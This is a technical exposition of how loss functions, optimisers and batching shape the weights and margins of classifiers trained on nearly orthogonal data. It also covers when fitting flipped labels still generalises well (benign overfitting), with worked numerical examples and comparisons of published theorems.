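Nearly all the results so far assume gradient descent and a loss with an exponential tail. On nearly orthogonal data, a different loss changes how a point's weight depends on its length, but points of equal length still get similar weights. A different optimiser can have a larger effect, because the classifier it reaches may not be a weighted sum of the training points.

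### Perpendicular points

When inputs are exactly perpendicular, they don't affect one another's margins, so we can work out training under each loss by hand. Suppose we train a linear classifier by gradient descent from w = 0 with very small steps. With a loss ℓ(m), where m is the margin of point i, the point's weight grows at the rate −ℓ′(m), and its margin grows ‖x_i‖² times as fast.

For the squared loss, ½(1 − m)², the margin after training time T is 1 − e^(−‖x_i‖²T). It tends to 1, so the weight tends to 1/‖x_i‖², as in the max-margin classifier. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), has slope −1 until the margin reaches 1 and slope 0 after that. All the weights therefore grow at the same speed, and the weight of point i stops growing at time 1/‖x_i‖², when it equals 1/‖x_i‖². The exponential loss approaches the same ratios between weights, but at the slow rate described earlier.

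Other losses have heavier tails and shrink like m^(−a) for large margins. The margin then grows at a rate proportional to ‖x_i‖² m^(−(a+1)), so m^(a+2) grows in proportion to ‖x_i‖²T. The ratio of two margins tends to

(‖x_i‖²/‖x_k‖²)^(1/(a+2)),

which differs from 1 unless the points have equal length. The next table compares two perpendicular points, one with twice the squared length of the other, at the end of training.

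| Loss | Margin of long point ÷ margin of short point | Weight of short point ÷ weight of long point |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, hinge, exponential or logistic | 1 | 2 |
| Tail m^(−3) | 1.15 | 1.74 |
| Tail m^(−1) | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| Tail m^(−1/2) | 1.32 | 1.52 |

A heavier tail makes the weights more equal but the margins less equal. As a tends to 0, the weight ratio tends to the ratio of the lengths, here 1.41, instead of the ratio of the squared lengths. A heavier tail also reduces the normalised margin, which in this example is 91 per cent of the maximum for a = 1.

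The ratio of the margins also approaches its limit much sooner with heavy-tailed losses. If the squared lengths are 1 and 2 and the loss is 1/(1 + m), the ratio is 1.27 at T = 10,000, which is close to its limit. With the exponential loss, the ratio is still 1.08 at that time, although its limit is 1.

When the points are not quite perpendicular, training with the hinge loss no longer gives exactly the max-margin classifier. An example is two points with label +1, squared lengths 2 and 1, and inner product 0.1. The longer point reaches margin 1 first and stops gaining weight. The shorter point continues to gain weight, which raises the longer point's margin to 1.05, and hinge training never lowers the longer point's weight to bring its margin back to 1. The final weights have a ratio of 2, compared with 2.11 in the max-margin classifier.

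### General losses in high dimensions

In *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, Lai and Muthukumar (2023) studied linear classifiers trained by gradient descent with a family of convex losses that includes the exponential loss, the logistic loss and polynomial losses such as 1/(1 + m)^a. They compared the limiting direction with that of the minimum-norm interpolator, which gradient descent on the squared loss reaches from w = 0.

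For the exponential and logistic losses, the two directions are the same exactly when every training point is a support vector, as Hsu and colleagues had found by a different argument. The condition for polynomial losses is much stricter, because the label vector y must be an eigenvector of the Gram matrix G, meaning that Gy is a multiple of y. Then G⁻¹y is also a multiple of y, so the interpolator gives every point the same weight. The earlier three-point example does not meet this condition, since its weights are not all equal.

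The directions can still be close when they are not equal. Suppose G differs from a multiple αI of the identity matrix by at most α/3. Lai and Muthukumar proved that the distance between the two directions, as unit vectors, is then at most a constant times

‖Gy − αy‖/(α‖y‖).

If the inputs have independent sub-Gaussian entries of equal variance, this is of order √(n/d) with high probability. The dimension d therefore only has to be large compared with n, while support vector proliferation requires it to be large compared with n log n.

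Late in training with a polynomial loss, a point's weight is proportional to its loss derivative, so points with large weights have small margins. But if G is close to αI, each margin is about α times the weight, so margins increase with weight. Both relations can hold only if the weights are nearly equal. In the earlier example of ten points with equal inner products and p = 3, the loss 1/(1 + m) gives a minority point 1.25 times the weight of a majority point, compared with 1.36 for the exponential loss.

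A small distance between directions doesn't bound τ. With a hundred points of equal weight, setting one weight to zero moves the direction by only about 0.1. The theorem can therefore hold even if a few points have no influence.

Lai and Muthukumar also treated more than two classes, where the classifier has one weight vector per class. For multiclass versions of the same losses, each class's vector is close in direction to a minimum-norm interpolator, with the same form of bound. They treated cross-entropy, the usual extension of the logistic loss to K classes, separately and found that it leads exactly to the interpolator of the labels 1 − 1/K for a point's own class and −1/K for the others, if a sign condition like the one for two classes holds for every point and every class.

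### Losses for classes of unequal size

A common remedy for small classes is to multiply the loss of their points by some Q greater than 1. With an exponential tail, this adds only about log Q to their margins, so the effect fades as the margins grow. With a polynomial loss, the effect is permanent. For perpendicular points of equal length, Lai and Muthukumar proved that the margins and weights of the reweighted points end up Q^(1/(a+2)) times as large as those of the other points. For Q = 10 and a = 1, the factor is 2.15.

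Rescaling the margin inside the loss has a stronger effect. If the loss at a small-class point depends on m/Q, where m is the margin, that point's margin ends up Q times as large, even with an exponential tail. Lai and Muthukumar attribute this effect to the vector-scaling loss, but their printed formula multiplies the margin by Q, which would shrink the margin by a factor of Q.

Mor and Carmon compared such margin adjustment with logit adjustment, which changes the constants added to the class scores. Constants included in the training loss become negligible as the scores grow, so the limit is still the max-margin classifier. Shifting the intercept only after training moves the decision boundary but doesn't change the weights of the training points. Another method divides each class's score by its own constant during training. This doesn't affect the limit when there are two classes, but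 with more it can leave some training points misclassified.

Keeping the weights uniform and shifting the intercept can work very well. Suppose two classes have 100 and 4 training points and equally strong signals, with strength ½ in Mor and Carmon's units. Their high-dimensional formulas give the following errors on the worse class:

| Method | Error on the worse class |
|---|---|
| Max-margin classifier without an intercept | 42% |
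| Best margin adjustment | 16% |
| Max-margin classifier, intercept shifted after training | 0.5% |

Margin adjustment gives the four points in the small class 25 times the weight of the others, so the noise in those four points dominates. The uniform classifier averages the noise over all 104 points, so when the signals are equally strong, its failure on small classes is largely a problem with the threshold. Mor and Carmon found that when the smaller classes have stronger signals, margin adjustment usually did better, if the classifier also learned an intercept.

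### ReLU neurons with squared loss

With a ReLU, gradient descent on the squared loss reaches the minimum-norm solution only approximately, as Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*. They studied regression with one or two neurons on random inputs whose effective dimension d₂ is at least of order n².

A single neuron with a positive output weight can fit positive labels but can do no better than output zero on negative ones. The minimum-norm solution therefore has to match every positive label exactly and only needs ⟨w, x_j⟩ ≤ 0 at the negative points. Lai and colleagues proved that this solution linearly interpolates a subset of the training points, made up of all the positive points and possibly some negative ones, with the negative labels replaced by zero. The negative points in the subset depend on the data,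 since one is included only if fitting the other points would otherwise push its output above zero.

Gradient descent reaches a slightly different solution from the minimum-norm one. In the theorem, every training point activates the neuron at the start, and the step size is of order 1/‖λ‖₁, where λ lists the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. ‖λ‖₁ is therefore about the squared length of a typical input. The first step subtracts a multiple of each negative point from w. The negative points eventually become inactive and stop contributing, but most of that first contribution remains in w. Since the minimum-norm solution gives the negative points little or no weight, the distance between the two solutions is of order √(n/‖λ‖₁) when both classes make up a fixed share of the data.

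The solutions are very close, as Lai and colleagues say, but only in absolute terms. The minimum-norm solution itself has a length of order √(n/‖λ‖₁), so the gap does not shrink relative to it as the dimension grows. The gap also depends on the step size. With perpendicular inputs and much smaller steps, a negative point would stop contributing almost as soon as its output reached zero, so very little of the gap would remain.

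With one positive and one negative neuron, each fits the labels of its own sign, and the same bounds apply to both. The assumption that every point starts active matters because, in simulations with a single neuron and random initial weights, a positive point that started inactive stayed inactive, and the neuron never fitted its label.

### Hinge loss with flipped labels

The balance argument of Kou and colleagues bounds the ratio between the loss derivatives of any two points. This bound fails for the hinge loss because the derivative drops to zero once a point's margin reaches 1. George, Murray and colleagues (2023) counted updates instead in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*. Each time a point x_i with positive loss activates a neuron, it adds the same multiple of x_i, up to sign, to that neuron's weights, so its total contribution is proportional to the number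 of these updates.

The training set has 2n points of length 1, n from each class. A share S of each point's squared length lies along a signal direction common to all points, and the rest along a random noise direction perpendicular to it. In each class, k labels are flipped, with k at most a small fraction of n. The outcome for a two-layer ReLU network depends mainly on S. The constants c and C in the table can differ from row to row.

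| Signal share S | Labels the network fits | Test error on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| At most c/√(nd) | All | At least 1/8 |
| From C√(log n/d) to c/n | All, including the flipped ones | At most e^(−cdS²) |
| From c/n to c/k | Only the correct ones | At most e^(−cdS²) |

For n = 100 and d = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, the first row applies below 0.0001, the second between about 0.002 and 0.01, and the third above 0.01. The second row also requires d to be of order n² log n, so that the noise directions are nearly perpendicular.

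The boundary at 1/n comes from comparing a flipped point's own contribution to its margin with the opposing contributions of the other points. Each of the roughly 2n correctly labelled points pushes the flipped point toward its correct class by an amount proportional to S. If nS is small, the contribution from the flipped point's own noise is larger, and the network memorises the wrong label. If nS is large, the flipped point eventually activates no neurons, so the network outputs zero there and the point receives no further gradient. A linear classifier would eventually fit such a point, because its gradient never vanishes while the loss is positive.

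George and colleagues bounded the total number of updates from correct and from flipped points, but didn't show that individual points receive similar numbers of updates. The benign overfitting result in the second row therefore doesn't depend on proving that the weights are uniform. In the first row, the inputs are so close to perpendicular that the linear max-margin classifier would be nearly uniform, yet the network's test error is at least 1/8. The sign of the inner product with the signal direction is a perfect classifier in this case too. Karhadkar and colleagues later used the hinge loss with leaky ReLU networks in lower dimensions.

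### Margins in other norms

Among all steps of a given size, steepest descent takes the one that reduces the loss most, to first order. Gradient descent is the case where the size of a step is its ordinary length. If the size is instead the step's largest absolute entry (the ℓ∞ norm), the result is sign descent, which changes every parameter by the same amount. Adam behaves much like sign descent as its learning rate decays. Muon uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

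These methods maximise margins in their own norms, which changes the KKT conditions. In the version that Gronich and Vardi use, the weighted sum Σ λ_i y_i x_i of a linear classifier equals a generalised derivative of ½‖w‖². For the ordinary length, this derivative is w itself. For the ℓ∞ norm, its nonzero entries have the same signs as those of w and occur only where the entries of w are largest in absolute value. The training points then determine the signs of w, but w need not be a weighted sum of them. If the only training point is (2, 1) with label +1, the ordinary max-margin classifier is (0.4, 0.2), but the ℓ∞ version is (⅓, ⅓), which is not a multiple of (2, 1).

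The multipliers can still be nearly equal. For a fixed number of Gaussian inputs in a very high dimension, the ℓ∞ max-margin classifier is close to a multiple of the entrywise sign of Σ y_i x_i. The angle between the sign vector and Σ y_i x_i is about 37 degrees. If the noise is equal in all directions and a weak signal is spread evenly over many entries, taking signs lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by about 20 per cent, the same effect as discarding 36 per cent of the training points.

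To test which margin each optimiser maximises, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to separate even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest ordinary margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest ℓ∞ margins. The pattern was the same for squared ReLU and ReLU, although their theorems cover ReLU only with an extra assumption.

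### Small batches

The results on other norms mostly assume that every step uses the whole training set, but in practice each step uses a small batch. Li, Tang and Zou (2026) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* that this difference can matter a great deal when the optimiser also normalises its steps.

One of their examples has two inputs, (1, −ε) in class 1 and (ε, −1) in class 2, with ε between 0 and 1. The inputs have matching signs in each coordinate but belong to different classes, so sign descent with batches of one point makes exactly opposite updates for them, and the classifier never gets both points right. With ε = 0.01, the inputs are 89 degrees apart and p is about 25, so near-orthogonality does not prevent the failure.

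Li and colleagues proved that momentum, which averages recent gradients, brings the margin close to the maximum if the average covers enough batches. Variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient with a full gradient computed at the start of the epoch, reaches the full-batch limit exactly. According to earlier work they cite, ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which does not normalise its steps, also reaches the usual max-margin direction if the step size is small enough.

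Without momentum or variance reduction, training on batches of one point can produce uniformity that is unrelated to high dimension. Li and colleagues analysed data in which each input is a positive multiple of a coordinate vector that belongs to its class. Because each step is normalised, it has the same size before the learning rate is applied, however well the classifier already fits the point. Every training point therefore contributes almost equally over an epoch, and the weights approach the average of the normalised updates. The direction of this average depends on the number of points in each class, but not on the lengths of the inputs or their margins.

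They tested this with 500 points in 10 classes and 10 dimensions. After 5,000 steps, the classifier was closely aligned with the sample average and clearly different from the max-margin classifier. Points of the same class are parallel here, so the data are far from orthogonal. Only the shortest input in each class constrains the max-margin classifier, so it depends on about 10 of the 500 points. Normalised single-point updates give all 500 equal weight.

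### Spectral descent with flipped labels

In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) examined how the choice of norm affects test error when some labels are wrong. Spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of Muon with full batches and no momentum, sets all nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1. In their model, each input is a matrix that combines a signal, whose sign matches the correct label, with a "shortcut", a rank-one matrix specific to that example. Shortcuts help the classifier memorise training labels but carry no information about the labels of new examples.

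Suppose first that the shortcuts are exactly perpendicular to one another in both their row and column directions. Every spectral step gives all the shortcuts the same coefficient, apart from the sign of the label, even if the loss derivatives differ widely. The signal part of a step also has a fixed size, but its sign depends on whether the correct or the flipped labels have the larger total loss derivative. As the signal grows, correctly labelled points gain margin and their derivatives shrink, until the flipped points have the larger total and the next step reduces the signal. The signal coefficient therefore stays bounded while the shortcut coefficients grow without limit. In the final direction, the shortcuts have uniform weights, the signal has vanished, and the classifier does no better than chance.

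Random shortcuts are only nearly perpendicular, and their small correlations preserve a little of the signal. Braun and colleagues proved that the test error then falls exponentially with n. In this limit, the loss derivatives of the correctly labelled points and those of the flipped points have equal totals. So if 10 per cent of the labels are flipped, the average flipped point has nine times the derivative of the average correct one, although the nonzero singular values of the memorised part are all equal. Under gradient descent, by contrast, a point's weight is the sum of its loss derivatives.

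The simulations used 100 examples, 45 per cent flipped labels and shortcuts in 100,000 dimensions. When the shortcuts had independent row and column directions, gradient descent generalised much better than spectral descent. When all the shortcuts shared one of the two directions, spectral descent was nearly perfect and gradient descent was close to chance. The earlier estimate for Gaussian data suggests that gradient descent's weights are within about 20 per cent of one another in both cases. Gradient descent does worse when the shortcuts share a direction because a new example's shortcut then overlaps far more with the memorised ones.

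Stopping early can avoid much of the damage from spectral descent. At w = 0 all the loss derivatives are equal, so the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones, and the first step gives the signal a coefficient of 1. If the shortcuts are strong enough, that step also fits every training label. With independent shortcut directions, continued training lowers the signal coefficient to about 0.003, according to the formula for the simulated setting, while the memorised part stays the same size relative to the sum of the step sizes.

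## Clustered data with flipped labels

The average Σ y_i x_i weights correctly and wrongly labelled training points equally, yet it can fit both and still classify new points well. Frei and colleagues (2023) explain how, using two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ. The correct label ỹ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is x = ỹμ + z, where z has d independent standard Gaussian entries, and the observed label y differs from ỹ with probability η.

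For a correctly labelled point, y_i x_i equals μ + y_i z_i, and for a flipped one it equals −μ + y_i z_i. With n_c correct and n_f flipped labels, the average is therefore proportional to

Σ y_i x_i = (n_c − n_f)μ + Σ y_i z_i.

The first term is the signal part. Each flipped label cancels one correct label, so as long as the correct labels are in the majority, the signal part points the right way. The second term is the noise part. It contains nothing that helps with new points, but it does contain the noise vector of every training point. When we multiply the output at training point k by its label, the largest terms are

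‖z_k‖² ± (n_c − n_f)‖μ‖²,

with a plus sign if the label is correct and a minus sign if it is flipped. Since ‖z_k‖² is about d, the average fits flipped labels as long as d is larger than (n_c − n_f)‖μ‖².

A new point's noise vector doesn't match any of those in the sum, so the noise part contributes only a random amount with standard deviation √(nd), which is smaller than d by a factor of √(d/n). The signal part still contributes (n_c − n_f)‖μ‖² toward the correct label.

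### Three signal strengths

If n = 100, η = 0.1, d = 10,000,000 and exactly ten labels are wrong, the signal part is 80μ. Each ‖z_k‖² is 10 million, give or take about 4,500, and the noise vectors of the other 99 points add a random amount with standard deviation √(99 × 10⁷), or about 31,500.

With ‖μ‖² = 3,000, the signal part contributes 80 × 3,000 = 240,000. A flipped training point gets about 10,000,000 − 240,000 = 9,760,000 in favour of its wrong label, so the classifier has memorised it. At a new point, the signal is again 240,000. The standard deviation of the rest is the length of the whole weight vector,

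√(80² × 3,000 + 100 × 10⁷) ≈ 31,900,

so the signal is 240,000/31,900, or about 7.5 standard deviations. The classifier gets a new point's correct label wrong about three times in 10¹⁴, and its error on equally noisy test labels is almost exactly 10 per cent.

| ‖μ‖² | Signal | Label × output at a flipped training point | Signal at a new point, in standard deviations | New points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
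| 300 | 24,000 | +9.98 million | 0.76 | 22% |
| 3,000 | 240,000 | +9.76 million | 7.5 | almost none |
| 200,000 | 16 million | −6 million | 335 | almost none |

The last column counts errors against the correct labels. At ‖μ‖² = 300, the weights are just as uniform and the fit to the training labels is just as good, but the signal is only 24,000/31,650, or 0.76 standard deviations, and the error on noisy test labels is about 28 per cent. At ‖μ‖² = 200,000, the signal of 16 million exceeds the 10 million from each point's own noise, so the plain average no longer fits the flipped labels. It classifies new points almost perfectly without overfitting. The max-margin classifier still fits every label, but only by giving the flipped points larger weights than the correctly labelled ones.

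In the middle case, the max-margin classifier is close to the average. The largest inner product between two training points is typically about 14,500, so p is about 7 and the proposition for linear classifiers guarantees a τ of about 1.4. Even if every flipped point had 1.4 times the weight of every correct one, the signal at a new point would be about 6.8 standard deviations. In fact, the flipped points need only about 5 per cent more weight than the correct ones.

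The classifier in this example is at an 82-degree angle to μ, since its length is 31,900 and its component along μ is only about 4,400. It still classifies new points well because a new point's noise is spread over ten million directions and is nearly perpendicular to the classifier's noise part. Chatterji and Long (2020) make the same observation in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* and compare it to a vote among many weak experts, which stays accurate even if some of the votes are reversed.

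### The range of useful signals

The average overfits benignly only if (1 − 2η)‖μ‖² is well above √(d/n) and below d/n. In the example these limits are about 316 and 100,000, so ‖μ‖² has to be between about 400 and 125,000. At 400 the signal is one standard deviation, and misclassifying fewer than one new point in a thousand requires ‖μ‖² to be at least about 1,200. The range is wide only if d is much larger than n. For a fixed n, ‖μ‖ has to grow faster than d^(1/4) but more slowly than d^(1/2).

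Extra dimensions of pure noise make it easier to memorise wrong labels, but they eventually outweigh any signal of fixed strength. Chatterji and Long saw this in simulations of the max-margin classifier. They used 100 training points and flipped 10 per cent of the labels. Each point had entries of ±1, with 50 entries correlated with the correct label and the rest random. The classifier fitted every training label in every run. As the dimension rose from 100 to 3,000, the test error in the settings with stronger correlations first fell and then slowly rose.

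In another experiment, the number of informative entries grew with the dimension. The test error stayed constant when the number grew like √d and approached 10 per cent when it grew like d^0.55 or d^0.65. The formula for the average predicts this, because ‖μ‖² is proportional to the number of informative entries and the signal, in standard deviations, is proportional to ‖μ‖²/√d. Earlier work by Jin shows that with a fixed number of training points and at most about √d informative entries, no method can learn a closely related problem, even without label noise. The simulations also show that benign overfitting doesn't need dimensions as high as the theorem assumes. For 100 points, n² log n is already 46,000, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant.

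### How many wrong labels the weights allow

Now let the weights differ, so that w = Σ s_i y_i x_i. The signal part is then μ times the total weight of the correct points minus the total weight of the flipped ones. For a τ-uniform classifier, the worst case is that every correct point has the smallest weight, s_min, and every flipped point has the largest, τ s_min. With a share η of wrong labels, the multiple of μ is at least

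s_min · n · [(1 − η) − τη].

This is positive whenever 1 − η exceeds τη, that is, when

η < 1/(1 + τ).

The limit is 50 per cent for τ = 1, 25 per cent for τ = 3 and 10 per cent for τ = 9.

The worst case requires the weights to line up perfectly with the errors in the labels. The signal part points the right way if the average weight of the flipped points is less than (1 − η)/η times the average weight of the correct ones, which is nine times for η = 0.1. Individual weights could differ by a factor of a thousand without reversing the signal, provided that the large weights don't fall mostly on flipped points, though such unequal weights would increase the noise part relative to the signal. Uniform weights guarantee that the signal points the right way when fewer than half the labels are flipped, but other weights can also meet the condition.

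A noise rate just below the limit is tolerable only with a strong signal and many training points. With equal weights, the signal part is 0.02nμ at η = 0.49, compared with 0.8nμ at η = 0.1, so ‖μ‖² has to be 40 times larger for the same accuracy. With 100 training points, there is also a 38 per cent chance that most labels are wrong, which makes the signal part point in the wrong direction. The expected majority of correct labels reaches two standard deviations at about 10,000 points.

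### Many clusters

Theorem 5.2 in the 2023 paper extends the argument to k clusters with centres μ_1, …, μ_k. Each cluster has its own correct label, new points are equally likely to come from any cluster, and each observed label is flipped independently with probability η. The noise around the centres has independent entries but need not be Gaussian. The theorem makes four assumptions, in which "large" means larger by an unspecified constant factor:

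| Assumption | What it is for |
|---|---|
| n is large compared with k² log k | Each cluster has about n/k training points, of which a share of about η are flipped |
| d is large compared with n² log n and with n‖μ_q‖² for every cluster q | The training points are nearly orthogonal and have nearly equal lengths |
| Every ‖μ_q‖ is large compared with k√(log(nk)) | The noise in the other clusters contributes little along μ_q |
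| Every ‖μ_q‖² is large compared with k times the largest inner product between two centres | The centres of the other clusters contribute little along μ_q |

If η is also below 1/(1 + τ) by a fixed amount, then with high probability every τ-uniform classifier fits all the training labels and has a test error between η and

η + exp(−n · min‖μ_q‖⁴/(C′k²d)),

where C′ is a constant that depends on η and τ. The theorem doesn't require the classifier to have the largest margin or to come from any particular training method, so it also covers the plain average. Overfitting is benign if n · min‖μ_q‖⁴ is much larger than k²d.

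The k² appears because only the n/k points in a cluster contribute signal along its centre, while the noise of all n points affects every prediction. The signal at a new point is about (1 − 2η)(n/k)‖μ_q‖², the noise is about √(nd), and the exponent is proportional to the square of their ratio. If the earlier example with ‖μ‖² = 3,000 had ten perpendicular clusters of ten training points each, with one wrong label per cluster, the signal would be 8 × 3,000 = 24,000, or 0.76 standard deviations of the noise. The error on correct labels would then be 22 per cent, the same as for two opposite clusters with ‖μ‖² = 300.

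The theorem doesn't cover two opposite clusters, because μ and −μ are as far from perpendicular as they can be. Frei and colleagues note that a small change to the proof would cover this case. Opposite clusters with opposite labels are easier, since every correctly labelled point contributes +μ to the sum, whichever cluster it comes from.

In one of the paper's examples, where d is the dimension, the centres have length of order d^(1/3) and inner products of order at most d^(3/5), with about d^(1/5) training points and d^0.05 clusters. The test error is then at most η + exp(−c·d^0.43) for some constant c. The exponent follows from the bound, since 1/5 + 4/3 − 0.1 − 1 is about 0.43. Because the number of clusters grows with d and their centres need not be perpendicular, the correct labels can depend on a growing number of directions.

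However, the example's asymptotic behaviour appears only in extremely high dimensions. The fourth assumption compares ‖μ_q‖², of order d^(2/3), with k times the largest inner product, of order up to d^0.65. Their ratio grows only like d^(1/60). If the constants in these growth rates are 1, the dimension has to reach 10^60 before the ratio is 10. With centres much closer to perpendicular, the assumption is easy to meet in far fewer dimensions.

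### Noise rates for the two models

Combining the theorem with the bounds on τ gives explicit noise rates. For the linear max-margin classifier, the four assumptions make the data so nearly orthogonal that τ is at most 201/198, or about 1.015. The limit 1/(1 + τ) is therefore at least 0.496, and the paper states the result for noise rates up to 0.49. For points of equal length, the formula for τ gives a limit above 0.49 when p exceeds 51.

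For leaky ReLU networks with equal numbers of positive and negative neurons, the paper's result holds for noise rates up to 0.49γ², which is 12 per cent for γ = 0.5 and about 0.5 per cent for γ = 0.1. The γ² comes entirely from the factor 1/γ² in the paper's bound on τ for these networks, and that bound is loose, as shown earlier. With the linear bound in Theorem 5.2 instead, the limit for the networks is also 0.49 for any fixed γ, provided the data are close enough to orthogonal. So there is no reason to think that a leakier activation makes these networks more tolerant of wrong labels.

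### Earlier proofs

Three earlier papers proved benign overfitting for two opposite clusters. All of them assume that the noise rate is below an unspecified constant.

Chatterji and Long proved it for the linear max-margin classifier. They analysed gradient descent on the exponential loss, starting from w = 0, and showed by induction that no training point's loss ever exceeds a fixed multiple of another's. This also bounds the ratio of the points' weights, because each weight is the step size times the sum of that point's losses over all steps. Their argument therefore relies on a form of uniformity, but with a looser bound. The multiple is at least 4 even for points of equal length, and a later step requires the multiple times the share of wrong labels to be at most ¼, so the proof as written can't cover noise rates above about 6 per cent.

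In return, it allows an adversary to choose which labels are wrong, up to a limit on their overall share. Theorem 5.2's assumption that labels are flipped independently matters more when there are many clusters. An adversary who may change 10 per cent of the labels could change every label in one of ten clusters, and the classifier would learn the wrong label for that whole cluster.

Their bound on the test error is η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d). The exponent has no factor of n because they bound the length of the weight vector by adding up the lengths of its terms, as if all the training points were parallel. The sum of n nearly perpendicular vectors of similar length is shorter than this by a factor of about √n. In the example with ‖μ‖² = 3,000, ‖μ‖⁴/d is 0.9, so with c = 1 the bound allows an error 41 percentage points above η. With the factor n, the exponent would be −90c.

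In *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, Wang and Thrampoulidis showed that every training point is a support vector when the noise is Gaussian with equal variance in all directions and labels are flipped at random. This let them analyse the explicit formula for the minimum-norm interpolator instead. They need d to be large compared with n log n and n‖μ‖², but don't need it to be large compared with n² log n. Their bound also has the n in the exponent. Since they don't need a bound on the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, their result is evidence that benign overfitting doesn't depend on strict uniformity.

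Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, extended the loss-ratio argument to two-layer networks with a smoothed leaky ReLU, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. Smoothing the activation makes the network non-homogeneous, so the theorems about convergence to KKT points don't apply. Frei et al. instead tracked the loss derivatives during training and showed that the ratio of any two stays below a constant divided by γ². The network can have any width, and an adversary may choose which labels to flip. The noise around the cluster centers must have a strongly log-concave density, which includes Gaussians but excludes distributions such as those with entries of ±1.

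The proof gives the same bound on the test error after every step, starting with the first. The network therefore learns to classify new points well almost immediately, and fitting the wrong labels later does no harm. The guarantee for fitting the training labels is much weaker. It requires a step size below 1/d², and in the example with ‖μ‖² = 3,000, guaranteeing that the network fits every label would take around 10¹⁵ steps, even if all unspecified constants were 1.

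| Work | Classifier | d must be large compared with | Wrong labels | Bound on error above η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and Long | Linear max-margin | n² log n, n‖μ‖² | Adversarial, small share | exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d) |
| *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* | Linear max-margin | n log n, n‖μ‖² | Random, small share | exp(−cn‖μ‖⁴/d) |
| Frei and colleagues, smoothed networks | Leaky, two layers | n² log n, n‖μ‖² | Adversarial, small share | 2 exp(−cn‖μ‖⁴/d) |
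| Frei and colleagues, k clusters | Linear max-margin; leaky ReLU | n² log n, n‖μ_q‖² | Random, up to 0.49 or 0.49γ² | exp(−cn‖μ_q‖⁴/(k²d)) |

The last row uses the shortest centre for the error bound and the longest for the dimension. The paper on smoothed networks cites a result by Giraud and Verzelen which implies that, for two opposite clusters with Gaussian noise and randomly flipped labels, any method has a test error of at least η + c·exp(−c′n‖μ‖⁴/d) in this range of signals. No method can therefore do much better than the bounds with n in the exponent, so nearly uniform weights are close to optimal for this problem, up to the constants in the exponent.

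### When the plain average is best

Wang and Thrampoulidis compared the plain average with classifiers that fit the training labels exactly, for correctly labelled data, by adding a ridge penalty (a multiple of ‖w‖²) to the squared loss. Without the penalty, training gives the minimum-norm interpolator. As the penalty grows, the weights of the training points become more equal, and the classifier's direction approaches that of the plain average. When no direction had much more noise than the others, a larger penalty lowered both their bound on the test error and the error in simulations, so the plain average was best.

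The result reverses when one direction has most of the noise. In one simulation with 30 training points in 500 dimensions, one direction irrelevant to the label had ten times the variance of all the others combined. The error rose with the penalty, so the interpolator was best. The plain average picks up a large random component along the noisy direction, where new points also vary widely. The simulation's parameters imply that the average's signal at a new point is typically only about 0.014 standard deviations, so it is barely better than chance.

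The interpolator avoids most of this noise because a large component along the noisy direction would push its outputs at the training points far from their labels. By a rough calculation, it misclassifies about 2% of new points. The training points in this simulation nearly line up along the noisy direction, so they are far from orthogonal, and the interpolator can classify new points accurately only by weighting the training points unequally.

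## One strong feature with flipped labels

Frei and colleagues also studied the case in which the feature with the largest variance determines the label. In the simulation with one very noisy direction, by contrast, that direction was unrelated to the label and ruined the plain average. Here the d features are independent, with mean zero and variances v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ … ≥ v_d. The correct label is the sign of the first feature, and the observed label differs from it with probability η. The features need not be Gaussian, but their tails can't be heavier than a Gaussian's. The probability that the first feature is within t standard deviations of zero must also be at most a constant times t, which limits how often it is close to zero.

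### From variances to near-orthogonality

Besides a minimum sample size, the theorem needs two conditions on the variances. One concerns the weak features, meaning all but the first. The stable rank of their covariance matrix is

(v_2² + … + v_d²)/v_2²,

which is roughly the number of weak features that share the noise. It must be large compared with log n, so that every training point contributes a similar amount of noise to the predictions.

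The other condition requires the square root of the effective rank, (Σ v_j)²/Σ v_j², to be large compared with n log n, with the strong feature included. This effective rank is the d₂ from the results on support vector proliferation.

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose there are 10,000 features, most of them with variance 1. If the first two have variance 100, the stable rank is only about 2, but √d₂ is 59. If instead the first has variance 10,000 and the second 10, the stable rank is about 101, but √d₂ is only 2.

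The effective-rank condition expresses near-orthogonality in terms of variances. A training point has a squared length of about Σ v_j, and the inner products between points are at most of order √(Σ v_j²) · log n. The ratio of the squared length to this bound is √d₂/log n, which has to be large compared with n. The condition also keeps the lengths similar, because no feature can account for more than 1/√d₂ of the total variance. Lemma 4.1 in the 2023 paper shows that if the conditions hold with a large constant C, then with high probability the data are p-orthogonal with p proportional to C, and R² approaches 1 as C grows.

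### Every uniform classifier works

Theorem 4.2 says that if η is below 1/(2τ) by a fixed amount, then with high probability every τ-uniform classifier fits all the training labels, and its test error is between η and

η + C′ · √(v_2² + … + v_d²)/v_1,

up to a logarithmic factor. Overfitting is therefore benign if v_1 is much larger than the root of the sum of the other squared variances.

As with clustered data, the theorem covers any classifier whose weights are within a factor of τ of each other, even one from a gradient descent run stopped partway. So on this kind of data, uniform weights are sufficient for benign overfitting, and a large margin isn't needed to explain it. The noise rates for the two trained models are the same as for clusters.

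In the proof, each correctly labelled point adds s_i times the absolute value of its strong feature to the classifier's weight on that feature, and each flipped point subtracts s_i times the absolute value of its own. Frei and colleagues bound the total from below by a multiple of 1 − 2τη, which is positive when the noise rate η is below 1/(2τ). This bound is slightly loose because it gives the flipped points the smallest weight in one part of the calculation and the largest in another. The worst-case calculation for clusters avoids this inconsistency and gives a limit of 1/(1 + τ) here too. With τ = 3, this raises the tolerable noise rate from 17 to 25 per cent.

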